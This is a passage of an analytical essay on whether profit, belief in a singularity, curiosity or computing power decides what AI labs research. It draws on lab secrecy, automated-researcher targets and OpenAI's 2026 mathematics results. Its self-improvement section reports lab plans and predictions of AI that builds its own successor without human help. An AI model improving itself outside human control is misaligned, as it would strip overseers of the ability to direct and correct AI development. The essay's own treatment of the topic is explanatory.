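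People who turned down a job at a lab would be a good comparison group for those who accepted one. Suppose that both groups expect AGI in 2034 when they apply, while similar researchers who never apply expect it in 2045. That 11-year gap would be due to selection. If, two years later, those who joined expect AGI in 2031 and those who declined expect it in 2033, both groups will have moved their forecasts earlier, but the people who joined will have moved theirs two years further. This would suggest that something at the lab changed their minds.

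If a lab's staff expect AGI sooner than outsiders do, the reason could be that their colleagues influence them or that they know more. To tell these apart, researchers could ask both groups dozens of short-term questions, such as what score the next model will get on a particular test. If the staff answer more accurately, they probably know something useful. If they are no more accurate but still expect AGI sooner, influence is the more likely explanation. People who leave the lab would provide another check, because they keep much of what they learned but lose daily contact with believers. This check should include people who left for ordinary reasons, such as moving to another city, as well as those who resigned in protest.

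Labs could also run an experiment without hiring anyone, by giving randomly chosen outside researchers an unreleased model for a month and comparing their forecasts with those of researchers who had only the public version. If access moved the outsiders' forecasts most of the way to those of lab staff, knowledge of the unreleased model would explain most of the gap between staff and outsiders.

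## Whether motives decide what gets researched

A motive can bias people's forecasts without affecting what they work on. An engineer who hopes for a cure for ageing and one who hopes to get rich may work on the same training run. Motives decide what gets researched only if they lead people with similar tools to choose different projects or treat the same results differently.

The most useful evidence about the profit motive is what companies publish and what they keep secret. The most useful evidence about belief in a singularity is how hard labs try to make AI improve itself, and the most useful evidence about curiosity is what labs do with an answer once a model has found it.

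### What influential papers praised

In 2022 the cognitive scientist Abeba Birhane and her colleagues published *The Values Encoded in Machine Learning Research*, a study of 100 highly cited papers from the 2008, 2009, 2018 and 2019 editions of two leading conferences, NeurIPS and ICML. Birhane explains in her doctoral thesis, *Automating Ambiguity* (2022), that they analysed more than 3,500 sentences and recorded which qualities the papers presented as desirable. Two people labelled 40 per cent of the papers, and their agreement scored 0.61 on a scale where 0 is no better than chance and 1 is perfect.

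In a study of 100 papers, 96 presented performance as valuable, and most did the same for efficiency and novelty. (*Metaethical Perspectives on 'Benchmarking' AI Ethics* (2022) cites a 2021 version of the study, in which the figure for performance was 87 per cent.) Only 15 per cent explained how the project met a need in society, and 1 per cent discussed possible harm. The share of papers with an author from a company rose from 24 per cent in the earlier years studied to 55 per cent in the later ones.

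These papers are dated, since even the newest came out three years before ChatGPT. They also provide little evidence about the profit motive, because curious academics want faster and more accurate programs just as companies that sell them do. A follow-up, *Automatic Detection of Research Values from Scientific Abstracts Across Computer Science Subfields* (2025), sorts the values in computer science abstracts into ten types, including performance, simplicity, understanding and fairness. Unsurprisingly, making money is not one of them, since researchers rarely mention it in an abstract.

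### Who can afford the experiments

Ahmed, Wahed and Thompson (2023), in *The growing influence of industry in AI research*, looked at money, people and computers. About 21 per cent of new AI PhDs in North America went into industry in 2004, compared with almost 70 per cent in 2020. Companies built 11 per cent of the largest AI models in 2010 and 96 per cent in 2021. The share of leading conference papers with an industry author grew more slowly, from 22 per cent in 2000 to 38 per cent in 2020.

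Thompson told MIT Sloan that people might worry about academics being "priced out", and that the research showed this was happening. Industry's share has kept growing since. According to Stanford University's AI Index, a yearly collection of statistics, industry produced 60 per cent of notable models in 2023, nearly 90 per cent in 2024 and more than 90 per cent in 2025. These figures aren't directly comparable with those of Ahmed and colleagues, who counted only the largest models. Universities still produced more of the most highly cited papers than companies did.

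*A narrowing of AI research?* (2020), by Joel Klinger, Juan Mateos-Garcia and Konstantinos Stathoulopoulos, compared the topics of papers from companies and universities and found that company research was less varied. Companies concentrated on deep learning that needs a lot of data and computing power, and gave less attention to other methods, to health and to the effects of AI on society. This comparison is a more direct test than the fact that companies build most of the models, which doesn't prove that they study different things.

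The profit motive could explain why companies train large models, but so could their greater computing power. A university department that suddenly acquired a data centre might start training large models too.

### What companies no longer publish

Secrecy is better evidence of a commercial motive, because a lab with plenty of computers can still publish its methods at almost no cost. In 2017 Google researchers published the transformer, the design behind today's language models, and OpenAI built its GPT models on it. When OpenAI released GPT-4 in March 2023, it left the model's size, training data and training method out of the technical report, citing both competition and safety.

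Google also became more secretive. In April 2025 the Financial Times reported that Google DeepMind had begun delaying "strategic" papers on generative AI by six months. The Foundation Model Transparency Index, which academic researchers use to score companies on what they disclose, shows a wider decline, with the average score falling from 58 out of 100 in 2024 to 40 in 2025, although the researchers also changed some of the questions. Companies disclosed least about their training data, their computing power and how their models affected people after release.

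Safety can explain some of this secrecy, since a company has good reason to hide instructions that would help someone make a weapon. But it doesn't explain well why a company would hide where its training data came from, which would help rivals and copyright lawyers more than someone planning an attack. Competition probably explains much of the secrecy, though OpenAI may also have been sincere about safety.

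Anthropic has gone beyond secrecy and limited what some customers can do with its models. Willison (2026) quotes its June 2026 documentation for Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5, which introduced the restrictions because recent models can speed up their own development. Jeremy Howard, an AI researcher whom Willison also quotes, objected that the restrictions increase the imbalance of power. He thinks a company that wants AI to slow down should also stop its own staff from using its best model for AI research.

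### Self-improvement gets a deadline

For decades, mostly philosophers and futurists discussed I. J. Good's argument that machines could design better machines. Engineers began with much smaller versions of the idea. In 2016, Barret Zoph and Quoc Le at Google trained one neural network to design others, using 800 graphics processors. They wanted more accurate image and language programs, a goal they could pursue without believing in a singularity.

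OpenAI set a schedule for the larger idea in October 2025. MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East's *OpenAI Sets 2026 Goal for AI Research Intern, Plans $1.4T Compute Push* reports that Sam Altman and the company's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, announced two targets on a livestream. Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, made his own prediction in May 2026, in Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026).

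| What should exist | Source | Due | Position in December 2026 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| An automated AI research intern | OpenAI target | September 2026 | Reached, by OpenAI's measurements |
| An automated AI researcher | OpenAI target | March 2028 | Not yet due |
| An AI that can make a better version of itself without help | Clark's prediction, "more likely than not" | End of 2028 | Not yet due |

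OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026), published on 6 September, defines the research intern the company had delivered as a system that can carry out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. By mid-August, agents in the research organisation were running 3.1 workdays for every workday of human labour. The median researcher was using more than $600 of computing a day at the prices customers pay. At $600 a day, 250 working days would cost $150,000, about as much as a good salary.

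The 3.1 figure measures how long the agents ran, so it doesn't mean they did three times as much as the staff. An agent that takes eight hours to do a one-hour job counts as a full day. People also had to step in at least once in more than half of the successful tasks that would take a person four to eight hours. Planning what to research was only a tiny part of the agents' output, and people still set the priorities. That fits the definition of an intern, but the 2028 target is much harder because the automated researcher should be able to set its own research questions, according to Fortune (2026).

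Anthropic described a similar programme in June in *When AI Builds Itself* (2026). The company says it is delegating a growing share of AI development to AI, and that this could eventually lead to recursive self-improvement (RSI), in which a system designs its own successor. Anthropic says it isn't there yet and that RSI is not inevitable. Drew, in *Anthropic Sounds Alarm on Recursive Self-Improvement*, reports that Claude was by then writing 80 per cent of the company's code.

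According to *RSI Is the New AGI*, Anthropic considers three futures. AI might remain less capable than the best engineers, it might keep speeding up their work while people control the research, or it might start improving itself. Anthropic thinks the second is the most likely. That sounds more cautious than Clark's prediction, but both could be right if a model could build its successor and people chose not to let it. The Japanese company Sakana AI has also opened an RSI laboratory.

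None of this proves that the labs did the work because they believed in a singularity. A bank with expensive programmers would also buy software that writes code, whether or not anyone there had read Good's argument for an intelligence explosion. The labs' programmers are among the most expensive in the world, so the first steps towards recursive self-improvement save money even if no explosion follows.

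The belief probably matters more for the programme's end goal. A company that only wanted cheaper labour could stop at the intern. OpenAI has set a date for the automated researcher while admitting that it doesn't yet know how to reach full RSI safely. One of its reasons for continuing is the hope that automated researchers could also work on alignment. Anthropic told Scientific American that the world should have the option to slow or pause frontier development. Few companies suggest that governments might need to pause a cost-saving measure, so both labs plainly think their work is about something more important than reducing labour costs.

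### A race to solve Navier-Stokes

Mathematics was the clearest test of the labs' curiosity in 2026, because they suddenly had many answers and had to decide what to do with them.

On 8 September OpenAI announced that an unreleased model had solved the Navier-Stokes problem. The Navier-Stokes equations describe how fluids move, and the problem is to determine whether their solutions always stay smooth or can break down. It is one of seven Millennium Prize problems, each worth $1 million. Aaj Tak's *क्या भविष्य में खत्म हो जाएगी गणितज्ञों की नौकरी?* reports that OpenAI ran about 10,000 agents for 88 hours.

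An opinion article, Truthout's *AI Company Leaders Capitalize on Fear to Lobby for Regulations* (2026), says a team at OpenAI chose the problem because of "viral Twitter rumors" that Anthropic had already solved it, and spent $15–20 million on computing to work on it. The rumours were wrong, though Levent Alpöge, who works at Anthropic, had made progress on the problem with Tristan Buckmaster of New York University, in what Alpöge called a year-long personal collaboration.

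The pair released their own work a few hours before OpenAI's announcement. According to The Straits Times' *Top maths prize winners warn AI race is threat to field* (2026), Buckmaster accused OpenAI of seizing on the problem after hearing of his research and copying his unusual approach. OpenAI denied having any access to their work.

If Truthout's account is right, people at OpenAI chose this problem that week because of a rival. They may well have been curious about fluids too, but that doesn't explain why they couldn't wait. The prize doesn't explain the rush either, since they spent at least 15 times what it was worth.

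### What the Fields medallists objected to

Three days later, in *A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics*, Tao (2026) published a declaration signed by 25 Fields Medal winners, including himself. They accepted that AI could now solve major problems, but objected to companies using such problems as a benchmark, a standard test for comparing models, because solving problems is "only a tool and proxy" for understanding.

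The medallists said that when someone solves a famous problem, it is usually because somebody has had a new idea. Other mathematicians then spend years discussing and simplifying the idea, until students can learn it from a textbook. If companies rush to announce solutions and move on, nobody may do that slower work, and the problem will no longer be available for training people or finding new methods. The medallists also complained that hurried announcements leave little time to credit earlier work.

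Cohn (2026) argues in *The technical debt of AI-generated mathematics* that people who lack understanding can't work out which question they need to ask, so a scientist can't simply ask for an answer and use it without knowing why it is true, as people often imagine. If so, even a company that cared only about useful results should want someone to understand the proofs.

### 4,000 problems and ten summaries

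OpenAI posted 722 manuscripts on 6 October after giving its unreleased model about 4,000 problems. The manuscripts form 372 groups of related results, as The Indian Express' *OpenAI releases 372 groups of math results from unreleased frontier AI model* explains. A group can contain a main result with its consequences or an alternative proof. The average result took about as much computing as three hours of ChatGPT Pro.

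One of the manuscripts proves the Unique Games Conjecture, which concerns problems that computers can't solve quickly even approximately. Another settles a question about operator algebras that had been open since the 1940s. OpenAI withdrew three manuscripts the next day because of a sign error and revised 14 others, according to Techno-Science's *An AI produces 719 novel mathematical proofs* (2026). At that point about 42 per cent of the main results had versions in Lean, a language that lets a computer check each step of a proof.

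OpenAI's explanation supports the medallists' description of its motives. The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Publishes 722 AI-Generated Math Manuscripts From An Unreleased Model* reports that the company expanded these evaluations because its existing mathematics tests had become too easy for its models. It needed harder questions, and unsolved problems were the obvious source.

The material OpenAI released with the proofs also gives mixed evidence about its motives. It published summaries of the model's reasoning for only ten of the 372 groups. A lab that mainly wanted to understand the results would have explained more of them, or released fewer at a time. But OpenAI also made the manuscripts free to use and promised to fund workshops where mathematicians could study the major ones. This suggests it wanted more than publicity, for which it could have released only the results with famous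 names.

OpenAI had also set up an advisory group of mathematicians in September. Business Standard's *OpenAI shares summaries of math problems solved by its unreleased model* reports that the group asked AI companies to publish results promptly, disclose the model, prompts and computing power used, and avoid turning the results into marketing. OpenAI published estimates of the computing power and the number of problems attempted. But it withheld the prompts and the model's name, according to International Business Times Australia's *OpenAI Releases 722 AI-Written Math Papers Claiming Hundreds of Breakthroughs*. The prompts would have helped mathematicians learn how to get such results, and might have helped competitors too.

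### The case for solving the problems anyway

Some mathematicians think the medallists behind the Fields medallists' letter were wrong about mathematics. In *Why I didn't sign the Fields medallists' letter*, Timothy Gowers (2026), also a Fields medallist, says mathematicians differ in what they want. Some try to understand ideas in order to solve problems, and others do the reverse. Gowers is closer to the first kind and didn't want to tell a large part of the profession that their temperament was wrong. OpenAI has given him early access to some models but has never paid him.

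He does agree that people learn from trying to solve problems, even when they fail. At about 11 he tried to prove Fermat's Last Theorem by writing out the differences between successive cubes. He failed, but he found a pattern that helped him years later, when a teacher introduced the same method. Children could still learn this way after AI has solved everything, just as they can still explore patterns in cubes now, even though Fermat's theorem was proved in the 1990s. A professional who needs a new result to get a job would be worse off.

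Proofs and Prompts' *Two responses to “A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics”* (2026) contains two other replies. In one, Timothy Nguyen, a mathematician at Google DeepMind, points out that people already rely on proofs they haven't fully absorbed. The proof of the classification of finite simple groups, a theorem about the basic building blocks of symmetry, runs to thousands of pages, more than any one person can absorb. He also compares famous problems to finding longitude at sea, which once attracted prizes and great minds. Satellites do it now, and nobody misses the difficulty.

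The comparison is fair for people who only want the answer, such as a sailor who needs the ship's position or an engineer who may only need to know that a formula works. It doesn't fit the people the medallists were talking about, who want to know why, because a sailor learns no astronomy from a satellite fix.

In the second reply, M. Levent Doğan, a researcher at LMU Munich, agrees that mathematics is about understanding but finds the declaration naive. He writes that companies of course have different goals from mathematicians, but that universities have also spent decades rewarding people for the number of papers they publish, so it is strange to blame machines for becoming good at producing them. This is the strongest reply, because it means that a reward other than curiosity already determined much of what mathematicians worked on. That makes the contrast between pure mathematicians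 and commercial labs less sharp, though it doesn't excuse the companies.

The labs can also say that many mathematicians like the tools. Understanding AI's *Mathematicians are grappling with the possibility that AI might eclipse them* draws on interviews with more than 20 mathematicians at a conference in July, before the Navier-Stokes announcement. Many of them were optimistic about AI in their own work, at least in the near future.

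### What 268 young mathematicians said

By the autumn the mood among younger mathematicians was much worse. Anna Brandenberger and two other researchers at MIT surveyed 268 people at nearly 60 institutions, about 85 per cent of them graduate students and the rest postdoctoral researchers. Around 70 per cent said they had become less likely to stay in academic mathematics, and 9 per cent more likely. Aaj Tak gives more of the results:

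- 76.5 per cent felt less motivated to work on hard problems because of AI.
- About as many said they would not be happy if AI solved a problem they had spent months or years on.
- 69 per cent feared that research funding would move from universities to private AI companies.
- 54.8 per cent disliked using AI for their research.

Some had also become reluctant to share unfinished work. The survey used an online form, so worried people may have been more likely to respond. The paper describes the survey as a picture of a short period, and nearly everyone answered before OpenAI released its 722 manuscripts.

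Even if the true figures are much lower, they show that a lab's choice of test can change what outsiders study. OpenAI needed harder questions for its models, and some young mathematicians lost interest in working on such questions as a result. VietNamNet's *76% nhà toán học trẻ tính đường bỏ nghề vì AI* reports that OpenAI and Anthropic have together promised $15 million to a fund for mathematicians. If Truthout's figure is right, OpenAI spent about that much on the Navier-Stokes problem alone.

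Terence Tao has stopped doing much mathematics so that he can deal with AI. He told Bumiller, in *Why one of the world's greatest mathematicians is on a 'war footing'*, that he fears companies are using AI mainly to test their models rather than to help science. In an October lecture quoted in The Indian Express article *As AI solves complex maths problems, researchers ask*, he called "further blind optimization of problem-solving alone" harmful to mathematics.

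### Whether the computers set the agenda

Another explanation is that motives hardly matter, because researchers work on whatever the available methods, data and computers make possible and then find reasons for it. In 2020 the computer scientist Sara Hooker described part of this as the "hardware lottery", in which an idea can succeed because it suits the available chips, even if another idea is better. The usual example is the revival of neural networks in the 2010s.

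Gowers's own group at Cambridge wanted computers to prove interesting theorems by copying the way people find proofs, which is close to what Newell and Simon wanted in the 1950s. Language models, which needed far more computing power, then overtook this approach by learning to prove such theorems without any of the group's insights. The group was as curious as before, but Gowers says that one of the main motivations for the work has disappeared. He still finds the question interesting and valuable.

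The large labs have also become more alike than their founders were. Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic all now train huge language models, turn them into agents and sell them to programmers. The labs' computing power would have been a better guide to this outcome than their mission statements.

Ease of checking also explains why AI labs work on mathematics more than history. A lab can train a model on a problem only if it can tell good answers from bad ones. The program Lean can check a proof automatically, but no program can check an essay on the causes of the First World War. OpenAI's work on mathematics therefore doesn't show that it finds history less interesting.

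OpenAI has published an unusually direct example of researchers finding other uses for computing power when they can't use it for one project. In August it restricted work on its Astra models for security reasons. In the following week, the computing power used for Astra-class models fell by 59.2 per cent in the training workloads it studied. The amount used for other models rose by 17.2 per cent, which made up for about 85 per cent of the fall. Those figures imply that Astra-class models had been using about a quarter of the total, and that the total fell by only about 2 per cent.

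### Choices that computing power does not explain

The August figures also show the limits of this explanation. The chips stayed the same, but the work changed because people at OpenAI decided a project was too risky to continue as before. In November, Anthropic also decided to delay its next training run, although it could have started sooner.

OpenAI had enough computing power to solve Navier-Stokes, but that doesn't explain why it tried to in September. It could have spent the same 88 hours on another Millennium problem or on a few hundred obscure ones. A shortage of computers also didn't force OpenAI to explain ten groups of results instead of 100, since the model had already done the harder work of finding the proofs.

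Publication is the clearest case where resources alone don't explain what a lab does. DeepSeek had fewer advanced chips than its American rivals, yet it published the training method for its R1 model, while OpenAI had already declined to describe how it trained GPT-4. DeepSeek's openness might come from its founder Liang Wenfeng's curiosity, his wish for respect, or the fact that a company trying to catch up has less to lose by being open.

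Computing power therefore seems to determine the broad method, while motives determine more of the details, such as which problem researchers tackle first, who sees the results, and when they stop. These details can matter a great deal. If a lab publishes its results at once instead of keeping them secret for six months, the whole field can build on them sooner.

### A fair comparison between labs

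A better test would compare groups with different motives but the same resources. A government could let several teams from companies, universities and nonprofits such as LawZero use the same number of chips for six months, starting from the same open model. Each team would write down its plans first, and judges who didn't know which team was which would sort the plans by purpose. If nearly every team spent most of its time raising scores on standard tests, the available tools would probably be determining what gets researched. If the university teams spent half their time explaining how the model worked and the company teams spent almost none, motives would look more important.

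Company and university researchers also differ in skill and experience, so the organisers should vary the rewards as well. They could let a random half of the university teams keep any income from what they built, and offer the other half a prize for the best explanation. Any difference between the halves would come from the rewards or from chance. But this would measure how people respond to incentives, and someone who has wanted to build AGI since childhood might respond less than most.

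Labs already have records that could help answer this question without an experiment. OpenAI dropped its cap on investors' profits in October 2025, which gave investors more to gain from a very successful product but didn't immediately give the company more chips. Suppose, using invented numbers, that the share of OpenAI's computing power that went to products rose from 40 per cent in the year before the change to 55 per cent in the year after, while Anthropic's share rose from 40 to 50 per cent over the same period. A general trend would then probably explain 10 of OpenAI's 15 points, and the new structure might explain only the other 5. The labs don't publish the real figures, but OpenAI could probably produce them, because it has shown it can sort its agents' work by type and report how computing power moves between models.

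Mathematics may soon provide a rougher comparison. On 11 October eight Chinese institutions launched the Yau Laboratory Alliance for Mathematics and Artificial Intelligence at Tsinghua University. The alliance hopes to bring together more than 1,000 scientists to build specialised models for mathematics. If curiosity affects what gets researched, the alliance should spend more of its effort than OpenAI does on simplifying proofs and teaching people to use them. Rivalry may also motivate its founder, the Fields medallist Shing-Tung Yau, who said at the launch that China was falling behind the United States.
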